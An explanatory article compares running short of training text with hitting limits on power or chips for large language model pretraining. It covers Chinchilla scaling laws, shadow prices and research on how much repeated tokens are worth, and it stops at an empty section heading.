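# How running short of training data compares with reaching a limit on power or chips

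## What a training run needs: text, model size and computing

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers build one in stages, and pretraining is the stage that uses the most text. The model predicts each next fragment in an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web, and the training software adjusts the model after every batch to make later predictions slightly better. Pretraining also takes a great deal of computing, which requires specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Text, chips and power are all limited, and since about 2022 researchers have tried to forecast which shortage will slow the growth of training runs first.

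A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages roughly three quarters of an English word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a forecast of how soon developers will use up public text, uses 0.8 words per token. The corpus is the whole collection of text, and its size in unique tokens, U, counts each token once, however many times the model trains on it. An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. A developer who makes R passes trains on D = RU tokens, so three epochs over a corpus of 10 trillion tokens give 30 trillion training tokens. For most of the history of large models R was close to 1, so people could use "tokens in the dataset" and "tokens in training" interchangeably. Once text is short, developers repeat it more, and D becomes larger than U.

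The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their number, N, ranges from millions in small experiments to hundreds of billions or more in commercial systems. Researchers score a model by its loss on text outside the corpus. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent.

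### What a run costs in computing

Computing comes in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the total is close to

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training needs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need fewer operations than their full size suggests.

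The total computation determines how many chips a run needs and for how long. In a 2024 analysis of the limits on scaling, the research institute Epoch AI reported that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, using 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days with about 27 megawatts of installed power. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives about 16 trillion training tokens. Doubling either the model's size or the number of tokens would have doubled the computation, requiring twice the chips, twice the time or faster hardware.

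### The Chinchilla law

A developer usually knows the budget C in advance, because it follows from how many chips are available and for how long. The choice left open is how to divide C between a bigger model and more tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with a simple formula. The field calls it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

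L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a model too small to represent the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too few tokens, and it shrinks as D grows. The exponents α and β set how fast each term shrinks. Both are near a third, so doubling N cuts its term by only about a fifth.

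The choice of constants matters when calculating with the law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed version made the fit worse. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

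### Why a budget implies a best split

With C fixed, adding 1 per cent to the model means taking about 1 per cent off the tokens. The bigger model lowers the loss by roughly α·A/N^α for each such step, in units of 1 per cent, and the lost tokens raise it by β·B/D^β. As long as the gain is larger the developer should keep enlarging the model, and when the loss is larger the model is already too big. The best split lies where they balance:

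α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Because α and β are almost equal, the model-size and token terms are about equal at the optimum. The table applies the corrected constants to three combinations of model size and token count that each use 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Figures are rounded.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
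| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

A gap of 0.02 looks trivial. But loss falls so slowly with computing that a well-balanced run could reach either of the worse results with only about half the FLOP. (With these constants, the part of the loss above E falls roughly as C^−0.18, so ten times the computing removes about a third of it.)

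Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model called Chinchilla. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, close to the bottom row. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and its training used about the same amount of computing. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across many subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. This is only one pair of runs, and Chinchilla's larger corpus may have contained more of the test material, a problem Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge for some of their language-modelling comparisons. The direction of the result has nonetheless held up well.

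A compute-optimal training run divides its computing budget between model size and training text in the way that gives the lowest loss. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. The original Chinchilla formula implied about 70, which contradicted the paper's other two methods, but a refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives around 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio barely changes across three versions of the original models' parameter counts, which disagree by up to 15.2 per cent. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, got about 25 with a different training method on much smaller models. A reasonable working range is therefore 20 to 25, though the exact figure depends on the corpus and the training recipe, and better text may lower it somewhat.

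Many developers deliberately train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model trained on far more tokens needs more computing to reach a given quality but less to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained at close to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio and the 70-billion-parameter version at about 10 times. They also note that models trained with the most computing tend to stay closer to the rule, because departing from it costs more at that scale.

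### Ten times the computing, three times the text

Hold the ratio at 20 and N is D/20. Substituting into C ≈ 6ND gives

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

The computing needed (C) grows with the square of the number of tokens (D), because model size grows in proportion to the tokens. Solving for tokens gives D ≈ √(C/0.3), so ten times the computing calls for √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens. At 25 tokens per parameter, the constant is 0.24 instead of 0.3, but computing still grows with the square of the tokens.

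| Computing (FLOP) | Training tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 13 trillion | 0.65 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 2 trillion |
| 5 × 10^27 | 130 trillion | 6.5 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 20 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which corresponds to roughly 13 trillion tokens under their formula. Epoch AI has put xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which it then had an estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last row is near the point where Villalobos and colleagues project that one run would use all the usable public human text.

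How fast the need for text grows depends heavily on the scaling rule. Before 2022, the standard advice, from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), was to put most new computing into model size: for ten times the budget, 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. If that were right, a hundredfold increase in computing would need about three and a half times the text, compared with ten times under the Chinchilla rule. Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to the model during training. The earlier experiments used the same schedule for every length of run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and biased the advice towards large models.

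Overtraining, which means using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, increases the text a training run needs. At a fixed computing budget, the number of tokens grows with the square root of the tokens-per-parameter ratio, so a developer who chooses five times the compute-optimal ratio needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text.

### Why a shortage is expected

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by a factor of 1.03 a year and pretraining compute by a factor of 4. The two figures are worth checking separately because they differ greatly in quality.

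An estimate that training compute grows fourfold a year is now on the low side. It matches what Epoch AI found in 2022 for notable models since 2010, but Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* later recommended an estimate of 4 to 5 times a year. Its *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times a year.

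The text figure is much less certain. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index and found it roughly constant over a decade, even though people write new pages every day. The plain text on an average page grew by 2 to 4 per cent a year. Between 2 and 16 per cent of old links stop working each year, so new writing could be adding around 10 per cent a year while the index stays the same size. Villalobos and colleagues settled on 0 to 10 per cent a year for growth in total text. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis projected 50 per cent more text on the indexed web by 2030, about 7 per cent a year. Kim and colleagues cite Villalobos and colleagues for their 3 per cent, so it is not independent confirmation, and none of these papers contains a newer direct measurement of the web. A growing share of what appears online is also machine-written, so it is less clear than it was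 what counts as new text.

The need for training text is growing much faster than the supply. Using five times the computing each year requires √5, or about 2.2, times the tokens, which is close to the 2.4 times a year by which Villalobos and colleagues found datasets were growing. Over five years, growth of √5 a year multiplies the need by about 56, while text growing at 3 to 10 per cent a year increases by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6. The figure of 2.2 probably overstates the recent need, because some computing now goes into later stages of training that use little or no new web text. Growth in computing may also slow, since the largest runs cannot outpace the supply of chips forever, and Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing at only 2.5 times a year. But even at that rate, the need for tokens would grow tenfold in five years. A slowdown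 would delay the shortage, perhaps by years, but the need would still grow faster than the supply. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for when a training run will use all the public text is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

### What "runs out" could mean

All these forecasts of text rely on a scaling law that, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out, assumes each training token is unique. Every run in the Chinchilla study covered less than one epoch. A developer with more computing than text can make a second pass over the corpus, which was worth nearly as much as new text in Chai and Xiong's experiments. The developer can also keep the number of tokens (D) fixed and increase the model size (N), accepting a worse split of computing between the two. Both options keep the chips in use and, up to some point,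 still lower the loss.

Developers can train on the same text more than once, but they cannot reuse power. The closest substitute is to run the same chips for longer, which they are already doing. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* reports that the time frontier models spend in training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that the longest economically sensible run is about nine months, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027. After that, a developer waiting for a power station or a chip factory could not add computation by extending the run, however good its text. A shortage of text reduces how much a model gains from each FLOP, while a shortage of power or chips reduces the number of FLOP. Because only text can be reused, it is unclear what it means to ask which runs out first.

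## What it means for data to limit a run

The word "bottleneck" combines two questions about an input. The first, supply, is whether a developer can buy more of it within the relevant period. The second, substitution, is how much the result suffers when the developer makes up for a shortage with more of something else. An input can be easy or hard to buy and easy or hard to replace, which gives four combinations.

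| | Shortage is easy to work around | Shortage is hard to work around |
|---|---|---|
| **Money can buy more** | A small developer has collected half the web text it wants | A university group has rented too few chips for its experiment |
| **Money cannot buy more in time** | A large developer has already trained on all the public text | A large developer's site has no spare power until a new grid connection arrives |

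The small developer can download more pages from a public web archive or train a second time on the text it has. Chai and Xiong found that a token in a second epoch is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The university group can rent more chips from a cloud company if it can pay. Otherwise, it has to run its existing chips for longer or train a smaller model. The large developer cannot buy more public text because nobody has written it yet, but it can repeat the text it has or enlarge the model. The developer without spare power can do neither, and until its power connection arrives, its run can use only as many chips as the site can power.

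The way an input limits a run can change with the period considered. Spending can add power stations and chip factories over ten years but usually not over three months, so any claim about supply needs to state a period. A hard ceiling is a limit that no spending can lift within that period. If the marginal cost is rising instead, the developer can pass the limit but pays more for each further unit of improvement. How well a substitute works also depends on the size of the shortage. One extra pass over a corpus is almost as useful as new data, but after dozens of passes, another may add nothing.

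### The shadow price of an input

Economists use a more exact test, in which an input limits a result if one more unit of it would improve the result. The size of that improvement is the input's shadow price. For a training run, the result is the loss, so the shadow price of text is how much the loss would fall with a little more text.

The test gives a clear answer when inputs are used in fixed proportions. A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so a factory with 100 frames and 150 wheels can make 75 bicycles. Two more wheels would let it make another bicycle, so wheels have a positive shadow price. Frames have a shadow price of zero, because even 50 more would not increase output. Output depends only on the input that is scarcest relative to the recipe, so it makes sense to ask which input that is.

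Language model training is different because, under the Chinchilla law, the gains from slightly more tokens and from a slightly larger model both shrink as the run grows but never reach zero. The table gives these gains for three ways of splitting 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP between tokens and model size, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. The last three columns give the fall in loss in ten-thousandths.

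| Parameters | Training tokens | 1% more tokens | 1% more parameters | 1% more tokens, 1% fewer parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 1.7 | 4.6 | −2.9 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.8 | 2.8 | about 0 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

For the run in the bottom row, extra tokens are worth 2.6 times as much as extra parameters. Both text and model size limit this run, but text limits it more.

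The last column is the one that matters to a developer with a fixed computing budget. It is zero at the compute-optimal split, so more text would not help that developer. In the top row the trade makes the loss worse, and a developer with still more text would leave it unused. Text has a shadow price only when the developer has less of it than the compute-optimal split calls for, and that price rises gradually from zero as the shortage grows. Computing has a positive shadow price throughout. A run that is short of text is therefore usually short of computing as well, and both constraints may be binding.

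### How much a sum understates the shortage

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts the same benefit from extra text whatever the size of the model. This makes calculation easier but is probably wrong when text is scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four corpora of 100 to 400 million tokens. For each combination they tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorising. Having a small corpus hurt larger models more.

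Their alternative, which they call SoftQ, is

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The parameter ρ controls how much the scarcer input dominates. When ρ equals α, the outer exponent is 1 and the formula is a plain sum, like the Chinchilla law. As ρ grows, the larger term in the bracket counts for more, and the formula approaches the bicycle factory case. Xu and colleagues fitted both formulas to the runs on up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the runs on 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

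Twenty small training set-ups are thin evidence about runs many thousands of times larger. But the pattern has a natural explanation: a small model cannot learn everything in even a modest corpus, so extra text does little for it. Besiroglu and colleagues also had trouble with runs that used little text for the size of the model. They left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models with similar computing, and they could not tell why. Estimates of the effect of a text shortage from the Chinchilla law are best read as lower bounds on the damage from putting all the surplus computing into a larger model.

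### Shadow prices in money

A shadow price in loss per token cannot be compared directly with one in loss per FLOP, but dividing each by what its input costs converts both to loss per dollar. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) shows that the best use of a budget requires the last dollar spent on each of model size, new text and further passes to lower the loss by the same amount. If another dollar of text would lower the loss more than another dollar of computing, the developer should move money to text until the two are equal.

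Bryant and Liu illustrate this with a fixed budget and a rising price of text. When text is free, the best run makes one pass over 320 billion tokens. When a token costs as much as 10^10 FLOP, a price meant to represent ordinary web text, the best run makes 2.7 passes over 120 billion tokens and spends 12 per cent of its budget on text. The loss is 2.14 in both cases. At a hundred times that price, meant to represent licensed collections, the best run makes 80 passes over 6.3 billion tokens and spends 63 per cent of its budget on text, and its loss rises to 2.30. Bryant and Liu chose the constants for overfitting to make the effect visible, so the 80 passes are not a recommendation. The example still shows that a developer responds to more expensive text by buying less and repeating it more, and that at first this barely affects the loss.

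A hard ceiling on supply breaks the condition. If a developer would pay twice the going rate for more power but no one can deliver it this year, then more power is worth more to that developer than it costs, and reallocating the budget can't close the gap. The size of the gap measures how much the limit hurts the developer, which a forecast of when the limit will arrive does not.

### Onset, half-value and saturation

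The effect of a text shortage grows gradually, so forecasters have to specify how large an effect they mean. Three levels are easy to define.

The onset point is the amount of computing at which a compute-optimal run would first need more unique tokens than exist. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is 0.3 × U² FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens available. For a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, the onset point is 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.4 × 10^27 at 25 tokens per parameter. Doubling the corpus quadruples the onset point. A developer's overshoot is its computing budget divided by the onset point.

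The half-value point is the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones. Chai and Xiong measure it by finding how much new text, seen once, would give the same loss as the repeated run. If a run makes five passes over 100 trillion tokens, 400 trillion of its 500 trillion training tokens are repeats. If it does as well as a run on 300 trillion new tokens, the repeats have added the equivalent of 200 trillion new tokens, so the run is at the half-value point. The average falls with each pass, so the last pass is worth less than half. In their experiments, the point came at about four or five epochs for models with up to 20 tokens per parameter.

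If the developer keeps tokens per parameter constant, compute grows with the square of the number of epochs, so training for five epochs takes 25 times as much compute as training for one epoch on the same data.

The saturation point is the amount of computing beyond which more computing no longer lowers the loss, for a fixed corpus and training method. In Chai and Xiong's fitted results for corpora of 0.5 and 1 billion tokens, it lies at an overshoot of roughly 40. Their runs used no weight decay, and they note that loss can keep falling as models grow on the same text with strong weight decay or with ensembling (averaging the predictions of several models).

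### Compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses a rival set of terms, which classifies runs by what would still lower the loss for a given model size and corpus. A run is compute-bound while extra tokens derived from the corpus, either repeats or paraphrases, still help. It is data-bound once derived tokens no longer help and only new text does. It is model-bound when even unlimited new text would not help and only a larger model would.

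The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give rough numbers for this, for a model with 70 billion parameters and a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Qin and colleagues fit a law in which the value of derived tokens depends on the model and the corpus. The table is based on a simpler assumption, that all the repeats and paraphrases together are worth at most one more corpus of new text.

| Regime | Loss | What still lowers the loss of this model |
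|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound | 1.974 down to 1.957 | More repeated or paraphrased tokens |
| Data-bound | 1.957 down to 1.899 | New text only |
| Model-bound | 1.899 | Nothing but a larger model |

A run in the top row has already used every token in its corpus, and new text would help it more than another pass would. Most people would call it short of data, but Qin and colleagues call it compute-bound because another pass still helps. By their definition, a run is compute-bound even if a tenth pass lowers the loss only slightly. It becomes "data-bound" only when derived tokens have saturated, whereas in everyday usage the shortage begins at the onset point. Their definitions also hold the model's size constant, so a data-bound run might still gain from more compute if the developer used it to train a larger model.

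The research papers have the same ambiguity. Chai and Xiong describe their results as a guide for when "unique data, rather than compute, are the binding constraint", yet many of their runs stop after two or four epochs, even though another pass would still have helped. Qin and colleagues would call those runs compute-bound. Xu and colleagues use nearly the same phrase as Chai and Xiong, but they assume unlimited compute and tune each run to the lowest loss it can reach. That is close to what Qin and colleagues mean by data-bound.

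The choice of definition can move a forecast by years, even when analysts agree on the facts. Suppose two analysts agree that the corpus holds 100 trillion tokens, that the largest run has just reached 3 × 10^27 FLOP, that computing grows fivefold a year, and that saturation comes at an overshoot of 40. If one counts from onset and the other from saturation, the first will say that data limits training now, and the second that it will do so in about 2.3 years, or in four years if computing grows by only 2.5 times a year.

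The size of the gap is uncertain for frontier models. Qin and colleagues find that the compute-bound range narrows as models grow, which could bring the two dates closer together. Their largest model had 600 million parameters, and the largest in the grid behind the figure of 40 had 361 million, so either result may change in models at least a thousand times larger.

### What a power or chip ceiling does to the loss

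A power shortage makes a training run smaller rather than stopping it, although people commonly picture it as a wall and a text shortage as a slow decline. A developer with a quarter of the power it wanted trains with a quarter of the computing, assuming the same type of chip and the same duration, and gets the loss of a run that size. In the table, which again uses Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the developer wanted to train with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP on 1.4 trillion tokens. With too little text, it makes one pass over the text it has and puts the remaining computing into a larger model.

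| Situation | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Loss if the developer doubles its computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.956 |
| A quarter of the text | 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.992 | 1.982 |
| Power for a quarter of the computing | 35 billion | 0.7 trillion | 2.018 | 2.018 |

Cutting the computing by three quarters raises the loss more than cutting the text by three quarters (0.044 against 0.018), because a larger model can partly make up for missing text, but nothing in the run can make up for missing computing. Even if the Chinchilla law understates the effect of the text shortage by half, the computing shortage still does more damage. The loss changes smoothly in both cases, so a slightly tighter limit would make either run only slightly worse.

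The two limits differ in the last column. The developer short of text doubles its budget and gains 0.011, about 60 per cent of what it would have gained with plenty of text. The developer short of power has the money but can't use it for a larger run until its site gets more electricity, though it may still have good uses for it, such as better text or research into more efficient training. Once the developer short of text reaches saturation, it can still buy more chips, but the extra computing brings no further gain.

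## What a repeated token is worth

How much a shortage of text hurts depends largely on how much a model gains from extra passes over the same text. Some researchers have found that a model trained for four epochs is almost as good as one trained on four times the text, while others have trained models that ended up worse after many epochs than after one. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers trained their models differently and compared the repeated runs with different baselines.

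### Two baselines

Suppose a model makes four passes over a billion tokens. Comparing it with the same model after one pass over those tokens shows how much the extra passes helped, which a developer with no more text needs to know before deciding whether to keep training. Comparing it with the same model after one pass over four billion different tokens, which takes the same amount of computing, shows how much performance the model lost by repeating text instead of seeing new text.

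Chai and Xiong made both comparisons. They report loss in bits per byte, which is the base-2 loss divided by the number of bytes in the text. An English token is four to five bytes, so 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 in the per-token loss used in the earlier tables.

| Parameters | One pass over 1 billion tokens | Four passes over the same billion | One pass over 4 billion tokens | Gain over one pass | Cost against new text |
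|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | 1.1343 | 1.0668 | 1.0605 | 0.0675 | 0.0063 |
| 252 million | 1.0837 | 1.0072 | 0.9955 | 0.0765 | 0.0117 |
| 1 billion | 1.0696 | 0.9791 | 0.9553 | 0.0905 | 0.0238 |

Across the nine runs, the largest model gained the most from repeated text compared with a single pass, but it also fell furthest short of what it would have gained from new text. A larger model has more left to learn after one pass, so it gains more from any further training, and would gain even more if the text were new.

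The half-value point rests on a formula for the value of a repeated token. If U_eq is the amount of new text that would match the repeated run's loss in one pass, that value is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

An η of 1 means that repeats were as good as new text, and 0 means that they added nothing. For the 59-million-parameter model, U_eq is about 3.4 billion tokens, so three billion repeats were worth about 2.4 billion new tokens and η is 0.81. For the billion-parameter model, η is 0.59.

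This measure becomes very sensitive to small changes in loss when the loss curve is nearly flat. A 59-million-parameter model that read 25 billion tokens twice reached a loss of 1.0308, against 1.0296 for 50 billion new tokens. That puts η at 0.85, but a change of 0.002 in the loss, which Chai and Xiong treat as the limit of what they can resolve, could put it anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. The flatness also explains how a run with repeated text can come within 1 per cent of the loss reached on new text when each repeated token is worth only two-thirds of a new one. Papers describe both situations as "nearly as good".

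### Repeats that fade to nothing

The four-epoch rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2023. The researchers trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for over a thousand epochs. In their central experiment, they kept computing equal by fixing a model's size and its number of training tokens, then reduced how many of those tokens were unique. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four epochs. At 44 epochs the models failed, with their loss rising partway through training.

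Their formula assumes that each pass over the text is worth a constant fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives an effective number of tokens,

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

which takes the place of D in the Chinchilla law. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value and also caps what they can add, because the bracket never exceeds 1 + R*. The best fit was R* ≈ 15, so no amount of repetition could make a corpus worth more than 16 times its size. The formula gives these average values:

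| Epochs | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of a repeated token | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Muennighoff and colleagues call R* roughly the "half-life" of repeated data, but at 16 epochs the repeats are still worth 63 per cent of new text on average. Their average value falls to half that of new text at about 25 epochs.

Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same idea to model size. In their fit, parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text lost value faster than repeated tokens did. They therefore advised developers to put more of any extra computing into epochs than into parameters. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, compared with 2.376 for one with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs.

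Under this formula an extra epoch can be useless but never harmful. Some training runs contradicted that. The loss of several small models rose at about 200 epochs and then fell again, and models far too large for their text ended up worse than smaller ones. The fit excludes most runs of this kind, on the grounds that a developer can always stop training or use a smaller model, and that stronger regularisation, such as more weight decay, would probably prevent the damage.

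### Repeats that do harm as well as good

Lovelace and colleagues put the harm into the formula. They fitted the Chinchilla law to runs of one epoch, used it to predict longer runs as if every repeat were new, and then studied the gap between the prediction and the measured loss. The gap was wider for larger models and for smaller corpora, and it grew faster than the number of extra passes. The simplest formula that captures most of this adds one term:

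L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × (R−1) × N/U

Repeated tokens count in full towards D, so they keep lowering the third term, but they also raise the fourth. At the common weight decay setting of 0.1, P was about 0.023. For a model with 500 million parameters making eight passes over a billion tokens, the penalty is 0.023 × 7 × 0.5, or about 0.08. A longer version of the formula with four fitted constants raises the number of extra passes to the power 1.7, so each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

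The models in this study had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained for up to 16 epochs, but the runs with repeated data used for the fit included no model larger than about 500 million parameters. On those runs, the simplest formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss, while the saturating formula, refitted to the same runs, explained 58 per cent.

A harder test of a formula is whether it gives good advice. Lovelace and colleagues used three laws to decide how to use a fixed amount of computing on a fixed corpus, then trained a model as each law recommended. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is again better.

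| Unique tokens | Computing (FLOP) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Saturating | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | | Added penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Saturating | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | | Added penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
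| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Saturating | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Added penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The runs on 500 million tokens are the most informative. Doubling the amount of computation made the result worse for a developer following the Chinchilla law or the saturating law, and better for one following the added penalty. When Lovelace and colleagues retrained two of the 700-million-parameter models, perplexity changed by no more than 0.04, so the gaps in the table are real. The added penalty's lead on downstream tasks is less secure, because the average score of one retrained model moved by 0.057 bits per byte, as much as its lead over the other two laws' models.

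They also found that the penalty depends heavily on weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent, to 0.007. But the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every budget when all the text was new, so a developer would want it only once repetition had become heavy.

### A ceiling that falls as models grow

Qin and colleagues kept the saturating formula but allowed its constant to change. In their fit, R* depends on the number of unique tokens per parameter and on the size of the model:

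R* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

where K is about 56,000. Like Muennighoff and colleagues, they take R* as the most that repetition can add, in multiples of the corpus. With 20 unique tokens per parameter the formula gives a ceiling of 14 for a model with 30 million parameters, 8 for one with 100 million and 4 for one with 600 million. Endless repetition would thus be worth at most four extra corpora to the largest of these models.

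Their models ranged from 14 million to 600 million parameters and their corpora from 30 million to 30 billion tokens. Unlike the other teams, they retuned the learning rate and weight decay as the amount of repetition changed, and the small models trained with the most repetition needed weight decay as high as 1.6. Letting R* vary reduced the fit's typical error in the logarithm of the loss from 0.028 to 0.020. They extrapolate that training for four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models should make fewer passes.

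The check supporting the extrapolation is weaker than it looks. Qin and colleagues fitted their law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 per cent. In Chai and Xiong's runs above, four passes over a billion tokens lowered the loss by 6 to 8 per cent, so an error of that size could hide the whole benefit of repetition.

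Qin and colleagues also tried paraphrasing, in which a small language model rewrites each document in a new style. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrases had a higher ceiling than plain repeats for models below about 50 million parameters and a lower one for models above about 190 million. Their comparison leaves out the computing used to write the paraphrases.

### Extra epochs per unique token per parameter

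Chai and Xiong's main experiment is a grid of 175 runs on web text. It covers five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, training budgets of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. Every repeated run has a partner with the same model size and the same number of tokens, all of them new. The extra loss from repetition followed a simple rule:

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R−1) × N/U

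The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The same combination appears in the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. The parameter count N must include the embeddings, which turn each token into numbers the model can process. Embeddings make up more than half of the smallest model and 15 per cent of the largest. Once Chai and Xiong counted them, they found almost no further effect of model size in the grid.

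If a developer holds the total training tokens constant, more epochs also mean fewer unique tokens, so z rises roughly with the square of the number of epochs. At 20 training tokens per parameter, ignoring the embeddings, the rule gives:

| Epochs | Unique tokens per parameter | z | Extra loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.061 |
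| 16 | 1.25 | 12 | 0.29 |

Four epochs cost little and sixteen cost a great deal, which is broadly what Muennighoff and colleagues saw.

The near-full value of a second epoch, 0.87 to 1.02, held at every budget. (Values above 1 reflect noise, since the differences at two epochs are close to the smallest that Chai and Xiong can resolve.) Later epochs lost value quickly when the budget was small. At 5 training tokens per parameter, η fell from about 0.9 at two epochs to zero or below at eight, while at 300 tokens per parameter it fell only to about 0.65. The half-value point followed

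R_half ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The half-value point rose from four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter to between 6.9 and 8.3 at 100 and between 10.0 and 11.8 at 300. Model size had little effect. The point moves later as the budget grows because more unique tokens per parameter reduce the harm of repeating text faster than more training tokens reduce the gain from new text.

These numbers apply to complete passes over a shuffled corpus. Replaying each portion of the text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats over separate epochs. Most developers repeat only part of their text, which does less damage than the rule implies. When Chai and Xiong mixed new text with a repeated subset, scaling the rule by the repeated share overstated the damage about fourfold. Even so, no such mixture clearly beat a run on new text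 alone.

### Whether repetition can raise the loss

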